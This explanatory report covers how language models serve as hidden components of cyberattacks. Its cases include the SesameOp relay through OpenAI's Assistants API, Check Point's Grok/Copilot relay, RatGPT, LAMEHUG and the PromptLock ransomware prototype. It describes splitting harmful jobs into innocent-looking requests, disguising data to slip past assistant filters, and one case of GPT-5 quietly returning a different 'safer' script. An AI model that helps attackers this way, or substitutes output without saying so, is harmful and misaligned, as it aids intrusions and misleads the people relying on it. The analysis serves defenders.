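# Language models as hidden components of cyberattacks

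## How a model becomes a hidden part of an attack

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Most people use one as a chatbot, but the company that runs the model (its provider) usually also sells access to people who want to use the model in their own software, and some of that software is malicious. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) listed five families of malware with AI features. Google's analysts had already seen three of them in real operations, and the other two were experiments. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work with little supervision.

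In many of these attacks, the model's function is hidden from someone who might have stopped it, whether that is the victim, the provider or the model itself. A model or model service used this way is a hidden component.

### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking into an organisation's computers takes many steps. The usual vocabulary for them comes from ATT&CK, a catalogue by the American non-profit MITRE that sorts attackers' methods by fifteen goals, or "tactics". Attackers gather information about the target and set up the accounts and tools they will need. They get into the network, run malicious code there, make sure they can keep their access and gain higher permissions. They hide what they are doing, and may break the security software that would report it. They steal passwords, work out how the network is laid out, move from machine to machine (lateral movement) and collect the data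 they came for. Throughout, they need a way to communicate with the compromised computers. At the end they carry the data off (exfiltration), damage the systems, or both.

The stages have no strict order and can overlap. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes Microsoft analysts' reconstruction of a break-in at an internet service company. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, a framework meant for authorised security testing, in which AI agents plan and carry out the technical steps. Seven minutes after the first command the analysts recovered, the operation had gone from surveying a server to querying subscriber records. By the thirteenth minute, it had planted remote-control scripts on three neighbouring servers.

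An implant is malicious software that attackers leave running on a compromised computer. Most implants need instructions, which attackers send through a command and control (C2) channel that also carries back the results. Traditionally, the C2 server belonged to the attacker, and its unfamiliar address in the victim's network logs could raise suspicion. Such servers now often sit inside legitimate cloud services, according to TechTarget's *command-and-control server (C&C server)*. An attacker can go further and use a relay, a service that passes the messages on so that the victim's computer never contacts the attacker directly.

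### Models that are present when the attack runs

Software reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. With each request, the program sends an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who has the key can use it. PROMPTFLUX, one of the experimental malware families in Google's 2025 survey, had a key written into its code. PROMPTSTEAL, another family in the survey, probably used stolen credentials.

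A runtime model call is a request that malware sends to a model while running on the victim's computer. The instructions for the model are often stored in the malicious program as an embedded prompt. Prompts, keys and providers' addresses are artefacts, traces of model use left in a file. An analyst who finds a prompt may be able to read in ordinary language what the attacker wanted. But an embedded prompt does not prove that the malware calls a model. FRUITSHELL, also in Google's survey, contains prompts meant to mislead AI-based security products that inspect it.

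This differs from the more familiar practice of having a chatbot write malware in advance. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an intrusion from June 2026 that the security firm Huntress investigated. An intruder logged in with stolen credentials and ran a script that mapped the users, computers and groups on a Windows network. The script had a placeholder for a server name, more fallback methods than it needed and too many colours in its output, and Huntress took these as signs that a language model had helped write it. But the script didn't use a model during the intrusion, so it could have mapped the network even if the victim's access to AI services had been blocked.

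Preparation of this kind is still the more common use, at least among people one provider has caught. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used models to develop malware and only 54 for lateral movement. Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of models to develop tools and other capabilities fell by 12% and their use to discover accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, a slight shift towards live operations.

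The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic noticed and could describe in enough detail to classify. It leaves out components that Anthropic didn't detect and those that ran on other companies' models, so the figure of 54 doesn't measure how rare live use is.

The line between preparation and live use is not always clear. Google's analysts describe an attacker, apparently linked to China, who consulted Gemini, Google's model, at several stages of a campaign, including for technical help once inside a victim's system. The attacker used the model during the attack but still had to act on its advice.

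### How text turns into action

A model on its own only produces text. A tool-using model, also called an agent, is connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, opening web pages or sending email. The surrounding program gives the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details needed to run it. The program runs that tool, adds the result to the text the model will read next, and asks for another reply. This loop repeats until the task is done or something stops it. The American standards institute NIST (2025) defines an agent by this loop, in which software acts on the model's output and the results become new input.

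Suppose an employee asks a model when the Lisbon office last ordered paper. The model outputs a search request, and an ordinary program searches the mailbox and returns forty messages. The model then outputs a request for one of them, the program opens it, and the model gives the date. Only the program accesses the mailbox, acting on the text the model produces.

The loop is useful to attackers, as it is to anyone else, because a failed step need not end the job. In the intrusion at the internet company, according to Decipher, the software lengthened a time-out after one attempt failed and tried again. When it could not connect to the outside directly, it sent its traffic through another of the company's servers. A person may have been guiding the overall operation, but the software made the individual adjustments at machine speed.

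### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The best-known attack on a language model is the jailbreak, an input meant to make the model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. In the simplest case, there is one prompt and one forbidden answer, and reading the two is enough to judge whether the model should have answered.

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. If the model complies, the candidate has given orders to a system they had no access to. This can happen because the model receives the recruiter's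 instructions and the candidate's CV as a single stretch of text, and nothing in its construction enforces a boundary between them. David C suspects that nobody will ever completely fix this problem. NIST calls the CV case "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from the direct kind, in which the person using the system types the overriding instructions.

Writers often treat the two terms as interchangeable. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, keep them apart, and their way of doing so is helpful. Injection gets the attacker's instructions in front of the model. Jailbreaking overcomes the model's refusal to carry them out. Some attacks need both, but if the instructions ask for something that the model would do for anybody, getting them in front of it may be enough. (Their word "promptware" covers prompts that exploit an application's language model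 to carry out a malicious, often multi-stage, attack; they distinguish seven stages.)

The point holds well beyond prompt injection, as an office example shows. Suppose a caller talks a payroll clerk into breaking a rule by reading out the director's salary. A recording of the call would show exactly where things went wrong. This is analogous to a jailbreak. Now suppose the staff are planning a surprise party for the director. The organiser asks an assistant which afternoon is free, orders forty sandwiches from a caterer, and leaves an envelope at reception for a colleague to collect. Nobody breaks a rule or needs persuading, and no single conversation would reveal the party if played back, because only the organiser knows how the errands fit together.

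Unlike the caterer, who would have made the sandwiches even after hearing what they were for, a model might well have refused if the request had stated its real purpose. Attackers therefore have a reason to leave the purpose out.

In an attack with a hidden component, the harm lies in the way many exchanges and other programs fit together, and each request may be acceptable on its own. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that some of the questions attackers put to Gemini would have been benign if the person asking had really been in the situation described. Guru and colleagues found that the number of different techniques for which an account used a model correlated only weakly with the risk score they gave the account (r = 0.27). The most dangerous attacker in their data differed from the others in how they chained the techniques together.

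Sometimes attackers have no refusal to overcome. In November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a framework similar to CyberStrikeAI. According to Decipher, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek dominated in the copies that attackers controlled, and the FBI attributed this to the models' capabilities, low cost and lack of observable guardrails in this use. Making other companies' models more resistant to jailbreaks doesn't prevent attackers from choosing DeepSeek's.

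### Hidden from whom

An attacker may hide the traffic from the victim. If an organisation's staff use AI services, its computers contact those services throughout the day. MITRE's separate catalogue of AI-related techniques includes *AI Service API*, in which an attacker's commands, and often the results, travel inside this normal traffic. The victim's logs may record every connection, but they do not show that some are unrelated to employees' work.

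Hiding the use from the provider is a separate problem. The provider receives requests from an account and returns answers, but it ordinarily can't see which computer an answer ends up on or what another program does with it. If the attacker has stolen the key, the account belongs to an innocent customer. An attacker who downloads a model and runs it on private hardware has no provider to hide from.

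A model works from the text it is given, so attackers may also hide their purpose by omitting or misstating it. One way to omit it is task decomposition, which means splitting a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. "Hide" is partly a figure of speech here. It means that nothing in the text reveals the purpose, and it implies nothing about what models understand.

An attack can use one of these forms of concealment without the others. Malware that asks an unguarded model for help in plain terms hides nothing from the model, but the victim's network may show only a connection to a respectable website. If an attacker instead runs an agent on their own machine, the victim's network need not carry any AI traffic, and the concealment concerns only the provider and the model.

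### The roles a model can play

The published cases and definitions describe six roles.

- As a relay, a model service carries messages between attacker and implant, as in Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), where malware used an OpenAI interface as a "storage or relay mechanism" for its orders.
- As a command writer, a model turns a description in ordinary language into commands for the malware to run, and according to MITRE's *Generate Malicious Commands* the model may be an outside service or one already present in the victim's environment.
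- As a decision maker, a model helps to select what the malware does next, a choice for which the program in TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) consults four models.
- As a searcher of the victim's files, an AI tool already installed on the compromised computer looks for passwords and other secrets on the malware's instructions, as Google's analysts observed with a credential stealer that they call QUIETVAULT.
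- As a hijacked assistant, an agent that belongs to the victim takes its orders from the attacker, and MITRE's *AI Agent* points out that such agents often already have permission to run commands and reach the internet.
- As a worker on split tasks, a model carries out one innocent-looking piece of a job after another, while the plan that joins them stays with the attacker.

A single attack can combine several of these, and the names are not yet standard. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues complained that ATT&CK had no entries for an AI system that links the stages of an attack or changes course without human intervention. The October release added a number of AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The relay requires the least of the technology, because the model behind the service does not have to write any text.

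## AI services as message relays: SesameOp and web assistants

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders investigated a network that intruders had been inside for several months. The intruders had set up web shells, small scripts on a server that run whatever commands they receive, and sent them commands from malicious processes kept running inside the network. To avoid notice, they had altered several Visual Studio utilities (Microsoft's tools for programmers) to load malicious libraries. The responders searched for other Visual Studio utilities that loaded unusual libraries and found files that could connect the web shells to systems outside the network. One of these files led them to an implant that Microsoft named SesameOp, which collected its commands from an OpenAI account and left the results there.

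### A message board at OpenAI

The account used the Assistants API, a service that let developers build assistants on OpenAI's models. A developer would create an "Assistant" with a name, a description and instructions for the model. Conversations were stored in "threads", which OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* describes as collections of messages kept on the company's servers. Processing a thread with a model was a separate step, called a run, so a program could store and retrieve messages without a model processing them.

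The SesameOp implant contacted OpenAI with an API key stored in its files, made sure that the account held an entry named after the infected computer, and fetched the account's list of Assistants. Each Assistant's description held one of three labels, which meant that the implant should wait, that an order was ready, or that a result was ready for the attackers to pick up. If there was an order, the implant looked up the message that contained it, deleted the message and the Assistant from the account, and ran the order on the victim's computer. It then posted the result as a new message and created a new Assistant so that the attackers could find it. Orders and results were both encrypted, so a person reading the stored messages would have learned little.

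A developer would normally use the instructions field to tell the model how to behave, but the attackers filled it with the reference numbers of a thread and a message. They used the service to exchange encrypted messages without asking the model to generate anything.

One part of the implant had "OpenAIAgent" in its name, but Microsoft found that it used none of OpenAI's features for running a model. A review of the account also found no use of OpenAI's models or services beyond a limited number of API calls. SesameOp is therefore a limiting case of a prompt-based attack, one with no prompt. Because the attackers never asked a model for anything, they needed no jailbreak, and training models when to refuse could not have hindered them.

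It is largely fair to say that SesameOp was not an AI attack, because OpenAI supplied only storage and a reputable web address. But that address was useful to the attackers only because so many organisations now have some reason to connect to OpenAI.

Microsoft's team found the implant through tampering on the victim's own machines, and its account doesn't mention the connection to OpenAI as part of the discovery. Microsoft has since published a search that lists which programs on a network contact OpenAI's API. The report covers a single intrusion and names neither the victim nor the attackers, whose aim Microsoft took to be long-term espionage. It also doesn't say for how many months of the intrusion SesameOp was in use, so the intrusion's length is only weak evidence that the channel was hard to spot.

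### The account and the API

Microsoft passed its findings to OpenAI, and the two companies investigated together. OpenAI identified and disabled an API key and an account that it believed the attackers had used. There was nothing to patch because, according to Microsoft, the attackers had misused the service's built-in capabilities rather than exploited a vulnerability or misconfiguration.

OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on August 26, 2026, but not in response to SesameOp. *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025) had announced the date a year ahead, before Microsoft published its report, and gave the commercial reason that a newer service, the Responses API, could now do everything the old one did. When OpenAI introduced the Responses API, it had said it would retire the Assistants API once the newer service matched it.

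Any copy of SesameOp still running on that day lost its channel, and a new key would not have restored it. OpenAI had not intended this effect. Attackers could still relay messages through OpenAI's service, because "conversations", the replacement for threads, also keep messages on the company's servers, along with other data such as the results of tool calls.

### Grok and Copilot as go-betweens

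An attacker who depends on an account can lose it, as the people behind SesameOp did. For *AI in the Middle* (February 2026), researchers at the security company Check Point looked for an assistant that could serve as a relay without a login or an API key. It also had to fetch any web page the user named, in a way that let data travel out to the page and content come back. xAI's Grok and Microsoft Copilot met both conditions.

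The researchers registered a domain and, with some help from AI, built a fan site for Siamese cats to act as the attacker's server. They also wrote a small Windows program to act as the malware. It gathered basic facts about the computer, opened a hidden browser window on the assistant's website, and asked for a summary of a page on the cat site. The program included the facts in the page's address, so the cat site received them when the assistant fetched the page. The researchers had planted a command among the page's information about breeds. The assistant repeated the command in its answer, and the program extracted and ran it. In the test, the command opened the Windows calculator, a traditional and harmless way to show that an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine.

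In a real case, the victim's network would show a visit to Grok or Copilot, and visits to the attacker's website would come from the assistant. An investigator who opened the site's ordinary address would have seen only content about cats, because the site displayed the command only when a request included the expected data.

In this case a model does take part, by reading the page and producing the answer. Its part is small, and the request looks like an ordinary question about what a web page contains. The user asking is the malware, and the page belongs to the same attacker. This differs from a prompt injection, in which text on the page turns the model against its user, although Techzine's *AI platforms open new route for malware campaigns* describes the page as holding hidden instructions that the AI processes. The assistant only passes on the command as text, and a program on the victim's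 computer carries it out.

The two services blocked some requests that contained obviously sensitive or malicious data, but the researchers got around these safeguards by disguising the data. A provider that inspects only the wording of requests would struggle to stop this technique, because asking for a summary of a page about cats is a normal use of the assistant.

### What the demonstration left open

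Check Point's scenario starts with a computer that the attacker has already infected, so the technique does not help an attacker get in, and security software on the machine might still notice the malware. The victim's organisation must also allow its computers to reach Grok or Copilot. Check Point Research showed that a message could make the round trip through the assistant, and argued that it would be easy to build fuller malware on top of this. It did not report how many messages a day such a channel could carry, how often the assistant would garble one, or how long the provider would take to notice a computer that asked about the same website every ten minutes.

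The researchers told both companies before publishing. Check Point reports that Microsoft confirmed the findings and changed how Copilot fetches web pages, but it reports no such response from xAI. According to Techzine, a Microsoft spokesperson thanked the researchers but said that attackers on a compromised machine will always try to use whatever services they find there, AI-based or not. The company recommended layered defenses to prevent infections and limit the harm when one succeeds. The spokesperson's point about attackers is convenient for Microsoft, but it is fair, because malware that couldn't reach Copilot would have tried something else.

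Check Point had not seen attackers use the technique when it published, and no report of real use seems to have appeared since. Malware that connects to the same companies' models has turned up, but for other purposes. Arghire (2026), in *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining*, describes a network of infected Windows computers whose malware has Grok choose from a list of predefined actions. A month later, Raghuprasad (2026), in *NIK C2*, described a command and control framework with built-in AI that the security group Cisco Talos had observed in the wild. Mascellino (2026), in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*, explains that the malware can fall back on its victims' own OpenAI keys to run its queries. In these cases the attackers use the model's answers, whereas a relay only has to carry the attackers' own messages.

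### RatGPT, the version of 2023

Two and a half years before Check Point's test, *RatGPT* (Beckerich, Plein and Coronado, 2023) described using ChatGPT as a go-between in much the same way. (A RAT, or remote access trojan, is malware that lets an attacker control a computer from a distance.) The researchers' program regularly asked ChatGPT to look at a website they controlled. If the site contained a command, ChatGPT included it in its reply and the program ran it. The program then sent back the output as part of the next address it asked ChatGPT to visit. The researchers used this method to retrieve a file of passwords they had planted on the test machine.

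Unlike Check Point's program, RatGPT arrived without the code for carrying out the attacker's commands. It had ChatGPT write that code on the spot, which required a jailbreak. This was the least dependable part, because the code often lacked functions it needed, and the program then failed to carry out commands or stopped halfway. The researchers also wanted ChatGPT to supply their server's address so that the program would not have to contain it. When they tried to have it derive part of the address from a simple mathematical sequence, repeated attempts produced four different numbers, all wrong.

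The relay also had practical problems. The researchers first relied on ChatGPT's built-in web browsing, but OpenAI switched that off in early July 2023. They moved to plugins, add-ons from other companies that could open web pages, but some of these disappeared from the plugin store or stopped connecting. ChatGPT's website often identified the program as a bot and presented it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from machines. A paid service solved some of these, with growing difficulty. ChatGPT also capped the number of messages, and the program used six before it received its first order: one to generate the code, four for the server's address and one to announce itself. After that, every check for new orders used another message, even when there were none.

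By 2026 most of these obstacles had gone away because companies had made web browsing a normal feature of their assistants and had opened some assistants to people without accounts. Check Point's program didn't need a plugin, a jailbreak or code from the model.

Beckerich and colleagues write that their simulated attack escaped the usual intrusion detection systems, but they describe no test against any particular product. They and Check Point both argue that such a channel could stay hidden because most organisations regard connections to a language model as legitimate. That reasoning is plausible, but neither group measured how well it holds on a monitored network.

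Some of the defences that the RatGPT paper proposes are more useful today than others. Scanning programs for embedded prompts would have worked against RatGPT, whose prompts a human analyst could read fairly easily, but not against SesameOp, which had none. Blocking language models on the whole network would stop every relay of this kind, but the three researchers already called that extreme in 2023, and few organisations would accept it now. Finally, they suggested restricting the websites that a plugin may visit, for example to domains above a certain age. Such a rule might have kept Copilot away from a newly registered site about Siamese cats, but only until the site reached the required age.

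### How much of this is new

Attackers hid their orders in ordinary cloud services long before they used AI services to do so. According to Check Point Research, those services have included Gmail, Dropbox and Notion (an online notebook for teams). This is one form of *living off the land*, the security industry's term for attacking with tools that the target already has and trusts. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) lists RatGPT among the ways attackers could extend the practice to language models.

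Given this history, SesameOp's method is hardly new, although Microsoft is right to call its use of the Assistants API novel. The same scheme would work through Dropbox, with the attacker leaving a file for the implant to find and the implant leaving another in return. Both versions have the same weakness, which is that the owner of the service can close the account.

Check Point's relay has a better claim, because it uses no account or key that could be revoked to cut the attacker off. Yet this has more to do with a business decision by xAI and Microsoft, to let people use a service that fetches web pages without logging in, than with artificial intelligence. An online translator that opens any page for any visitor could be open to similar abuse. If the companies required a login, the relay would differ little from one that used Gmail. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Assistants Used as Covert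 Command-and-Control Relays* presents the technique as a shift from AI as an aid in developing malware to AI as a working component of it. For the relay alone, this overstates the role of the model, which does little more than copy.

AI services do offer attackers cover that improves as more people use them. Some attackers evidently value this, because they have imitated AI traffic, apparently without using any AI. Researchers at the internet services company Akamai found a remote access trojan that sent its messages to a web address in the format OpenAI introduced for chat requests, which many other providers have copied. The address belonged to the attackers, who had rented space for it on Tencent's cloud. Each message was a single scrambled string, without the model name, conversation history and key that a genuine chat request includes. Akamai allows that a model could in theory have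 been behind the address, but considers the setup camouflage.

The disguise was weak. Akamai compared the address with 151 others of the same kind that its customers used, and found that all the genuine traffic followed roughly the same format, although no formal standard requires it. The disguise also didn't hide the malicious file itself, which had already been flagged by VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. SesameOp was better disguised because its messages actually went to OpenAI.

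How well the cover works depends on the victim. One more program calling OpenAI's API would be hard to notice at a software company where hundreds may do so in a day. But even one programming tool contacting the API would look very odd in the accounts department of a firm that has never bought access to it.

An AI service also has drawbacks as a relay that a plain storage service doesn't. Dropbox returns a file unchanged, but a model may summarise a message, shorten it or decline to repeat it. The provider can also change or withdraw a feature for everyone at once, which affects even attackers who have no account to lose. When OpenAI turned off browsing in 2023, RatGPT stopped working without anyone having to find it. Microsoft's change to Copilot targeted the behaviour, regardless of who might be exploiting it.

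An AI service can generate instructions as well as relay them, whereas a storage service such as Dropbox can only hold commands that someone has written. Malware that exchanges messages through Grok or Copilot could use the same connection to get instructions from the model on what to do with the infected computer. Check Point sees this possibility as the real significance of its demonstration and the relay as mainly a first step.

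## Malware that asks a model for commands: LAMEHUG and PromptLock

Seven months before Check Point published its test, someone emailed Ukrainian officials a program that got its commands from a language model. Its discoverers named it LAMEHUG, and Google tracks it as PROMPTSTEAL. News of PromptLock, ransomware that used a model to write its code while running, came the following month. PromptLock turned out to be a university research project.

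LAMEHUG and PromptLock both get their commands by calling a language model at runtime, whereas ordinary malware runs commands that its author wrote in advance or sends through a C2 channel. Each program sends the model an embedded prompt describing what a piece of code should do, extracts the code from the reply and runs it with whatever permissions the program has on the machine.

LAMEHUG sends the attackers whatever its commands have collected, without returning the results to the model. PromptLock does return the results to the model, which assesses whether the code worked and can rewrite it.

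### LAMEHUG in Ukraine

CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) reports that on July 10, 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency team learned of emails circulating among government bodies, supposedly from an official at the relevant ministry. The sender had used a compromised email account. The attachment looked like a zipped PDF but contained a Python program packaged to run on Windows. The team later found two variants that sent stolen data out in different ways. One had the file name of an uncensored AI image generator, and Google Threat Intelligence Group describes the malware guiding the user through making an image while it queried the model in the background.

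The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a code-writing model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download it, but the attackers used a copy on Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts and runs models for its users.

LAMEHUG used the model to write two sets of commands. The first was meant to list the computer's hardware, running processes, services and network connections in a text file. The second was meant to search the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders for Office, PDF and text files and copy them all to one place. The malware ran the commands without checking them and uploaded the collected information and files to the attackers.

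These requests did not require a jailbreak, because a technician taking inventory of an office's computers might want the same commands. Hugging Face could not tell from the wording that the documents belonged to someone else. The attackers were less successful at hiding the malware's delivery. CERT-UA's account begins with a report of the emails rather than an alert about traffic to Hugging Face.

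### Who was behind it

CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28 "with a moderate level of confidence". *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that CERT-UA belongs to, describes APT28 as a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that the Ukrainians had not given their reasons.

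Later accounts tend to leave out the word "moderate". MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) lists the malware as attributed to APT28, and Google's analysts state as fact that the group used it against Ukraine. Google may well have evidence of its own, because it says it identified the malware in June, a month before CERT-UA heard about the emails. But it hasn't published that evidence, and outsiders can't check its attribution or CERT-UA's.

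### What the model added

The model seems to have added very little. Both prompts were fixed, and neither included anything about the infected computer. Although LAMEHUG generated its commands dynamically and in real time, as MITRE ATT&CK says, the model could not adapt them to the machine or correct them if they failed. The attackers had even specified the folders to search. Anyone able to write the rest of LAMEHUG could have written the commands too, and fixed commands would have worked without a connection to Hugging Face.

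The design kept the commands out of the file, where a scanner might have recognised them, and let the malware contact a reputable platform instead of an unknown server. But the file contained a prompt and the address of an AI service, which defenders can also search for.

The attackers may have been only testing the technique. Google's analysts say LAMEHUG was the first malware they had seen querying a language model in live operations. They also found later samples with better disguised code and a different C2 method, so the attackers evidently thought LAMEHUG worth developing further, though not necessarily because of its use of the model.

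### PromptLock, a prototype that ESET found

On August 27, 2025, the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. (Ransomware encrypts or steals a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment.) ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal and had not seen them used in an attack. It considered PromptLock a proof of concept, but said the threat it represented was "very real".

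Researchers at New York University's engineering school built PromptLock. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal during testing, and that ESET found it without knowing its origin. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned who had made it two days after its announcement. On September 3, ESET added a correction to its article but maintained that the samples were "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware".

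PromptLock never had a victim, so calling it a "first-ever" case of AI malware is generous. In *AI Malware*, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future counts four "first-ever" reports of AI malware or AI attacks between July and November 2025, including those about LAMEHUG and PromptLock. The company regards many such announcements as narrow demonstrations with unclear real-world effects.

### How the prototype worked

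*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that contains prompts for each stage of an attack and a small interpreter for the scripting language Lua. The interpreter lets the program run code the model writes in memory, without saving it to disk.

The program first surveys the computer and lists the user's files. It then has the model pick out files that look sensitive, and tries to read them. Next, the model chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy these files, and writes the code to do it. Finally, the model writes a ransom note that can mention the victim's name and particular files.

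For most tasks that need code, PromptLock runs the model's script, then sends the output back and asks the model to judge whether the script worked. If the script failed, the model's comments go into the next attempt. LAMEHUG had no such feedback loop, so one faulty command could have ruined its search.

The researchers didn't use jailbreak techniques. They relied on a simple form of task decomposition and presented each task as a legitimate request.

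The researchers tested two models that OpenAI had released for anyone to download, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and ran both on their own hardware. The models have roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training.

### How well it did

Raz and colleagues used three test machines: a Windows personal computer, a Linux company server and a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) acting as an industrial controller. For each machine, they prepared ten collections of 200 to 500 files and planted ten sensitive files in every collection. They report the following success rates, as percentages of runs.

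| Task | 120b, PC | 120b, server | 120b, controller | 20b, PC | 20b, server | 20b, controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey the computer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| List the files | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pick out sensitive files | 100 | 90 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Read their contents | 20 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Choose an attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
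| Steal (PC), encrypt (server) or destroy (controller) | 70 | 90 | 100 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Write the ransom note | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The larger model did badly at reading files because it often refused. In one closely monitored run on the server, it refused repeated requests to write code that would print the contents of private files. After about twelve seconds, the program moved on. The same model then chose encryption and wrote the code for it, and the program encrypted nine of the ten planted files. The refusal prevented only a personalised ransom note. A 100% success rate for the notes therefore can't mean that every note drew on the contents of the victim's files.

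The figures for picking out sensitive files also look better than they should. The paper defines success at this stage as finding all ten planted files, but in a separate count the larger model found 83% of them on the personal computer, 78% on the server and only 48% on the controller. The smaller model found 78%, 72% and 38%. The researchers must have applied a looser standard in the table. The personal computer was probably the easiest case, because some of its planted files had names that identified them as a list of social security numbers or an export of passwords. The controller's planted files included configuration files, which matter to the machine but don't look private.

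Theft was the least reliable of the three attacks. The paper's text gives a success rate of 65% for it, although the two figures in the table average 60%. The program had fixed code for uploading files in case the model's script failed.

Encryption worked more often, but the smaller model followed the intended method correctly in only one of its eight successful runs, even though the prompt outlined it. The larger model always followed it correctly. Most of the smaller model's mistakes were minor, and the attackers could have allowed for them when decrypting. In rare cases, the encryption might have been weak or the files impossible to recover. Unrecoverable files would be a commercial problem for a ransomware gang, because victims pay in the hope of getting their files back.

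A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge. Raz and colleagues put the cost at about $0.70 at the prices for GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, but they ran nothing on GPT-5. They avoided hosted models partly because providers block requests related to ransomware and may suspend the account, so the $0.70 estimate is for a service that might have refused the attacker's requests. They add that smaller downloadable models could reduce the cost to zero, but this leaves out hardware and electricity.

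### What the laboratory left out

The test started on a computer the attacker had already infected. The prototype didn't try to gain higher permissions, keep its access, evade security software or spread to other machines, all of which a real ransomware gang would usually have to do. Each percentage in the table comes from ten runs, and the researchers had decided beforehand which attack suited which machine.

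They also argue that such ransomware would be hard to notice. No two pieces of generated code were identical, and the monitored run showed none of the heavy disk and processor activity typical of conventional ransomware. The variation in the code does make detection harder for scanners that look for known files. The low activity is weaker evidence, because the program encrypted only nine files, which almost any program could do quietly. An attacker who wants to paralyse a company may have to encrypt far more.

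NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* presents Google's November 2025 survey as confirmation that attackers were now building malware similar to PromptLock. The similarity is limited. LAMEHUG used the same basic technique, but the model wrote only two sets of commands and LAMEHUG's developers made every decision. The only ransomware in the survey was PromptLock itself.

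### PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE

Google's analysts have described two other programs that request code from a model while running, in both cases Gemini.

According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), the analysts found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025 while scanning uploads to VirusTotal. It requested code to help it escape antivirus software, and one version was meant to have Gemini rewrite the whole program every hour. But in the samples, the author had disabled its update function and had limited its calls to Gemini. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX couldn't compromise a computer or network in that state, and shut down the accounts and other assets behind it. Only PROMPTSTEAL was the first known case of AI-powered malware in a real attack, although Axios introduced both programs that way.

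HONESTCUE, which appeared in September 2025, asks Gemini for a short program that downloads and starts further malware. It then builds and runs that program in memory, so the generated code leaves no file on the disk. Google Threat Intelligence Group considers it unlikely that anyone would see the prompt as malicious out of context, which is reasonable, since software updaters also download and start programs. The analysts attribute HONESTCUE to one person or a small group and think it is probably still a proof of concept. A single VirusTotal user had submitted many slightly different samples, perhaps to see which ones antivirus products would catch.

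This leaves LAMEHUG as the only one of the four with a known use in real operations.

### The dispute over whether it matters

Google's survey covered five malware families, three of which its analysts had seen in operations. Ars Technica's headline the day the survey came out, *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025), therefore went too far, though sceptics have better arguments than this one.

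Several of them come from Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017. He argued that PROMPTFLUX has no method of its own for evading antivirus software and queries Gemini for one, but that Gemini can't supply one either. A security consultant relayed this argument to Assured Intelligence (2025). *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) is based on an interview in which Hutchins expanded on it. Malware that rewrites itself has existed for decades, he said, and criminals can buy good tools for it. The security industry responded long ago by watching what programs do instead of what their code looks like. Using a model to do the rewriting gives attackers a worse version of something they already have. In his own tests, Hutchins also found that models tend to suggest the most common way of doing something malicious, which is also the way security products are most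 likely to recognise.

The model can also return code that doesn't do what was asked. ThreatCluster's *LLM-generated malware is improving, but don't expect autonomous attacks tomorrow* covers an experiment in which GPT-5 responded to a request for a malicious script with a "safer" one that did something else, instead of refusing. A human attacker would probably notice the substitution and try again, but malware like LAMEHUG runs whatever it receives, so it would run the substitute and continue.

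The largest set of figures supporting the sceptics comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found that twelve had appeared on customers' computers. The company's products had detected all twelve. Most of the other samples were research code, tests by security teams or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

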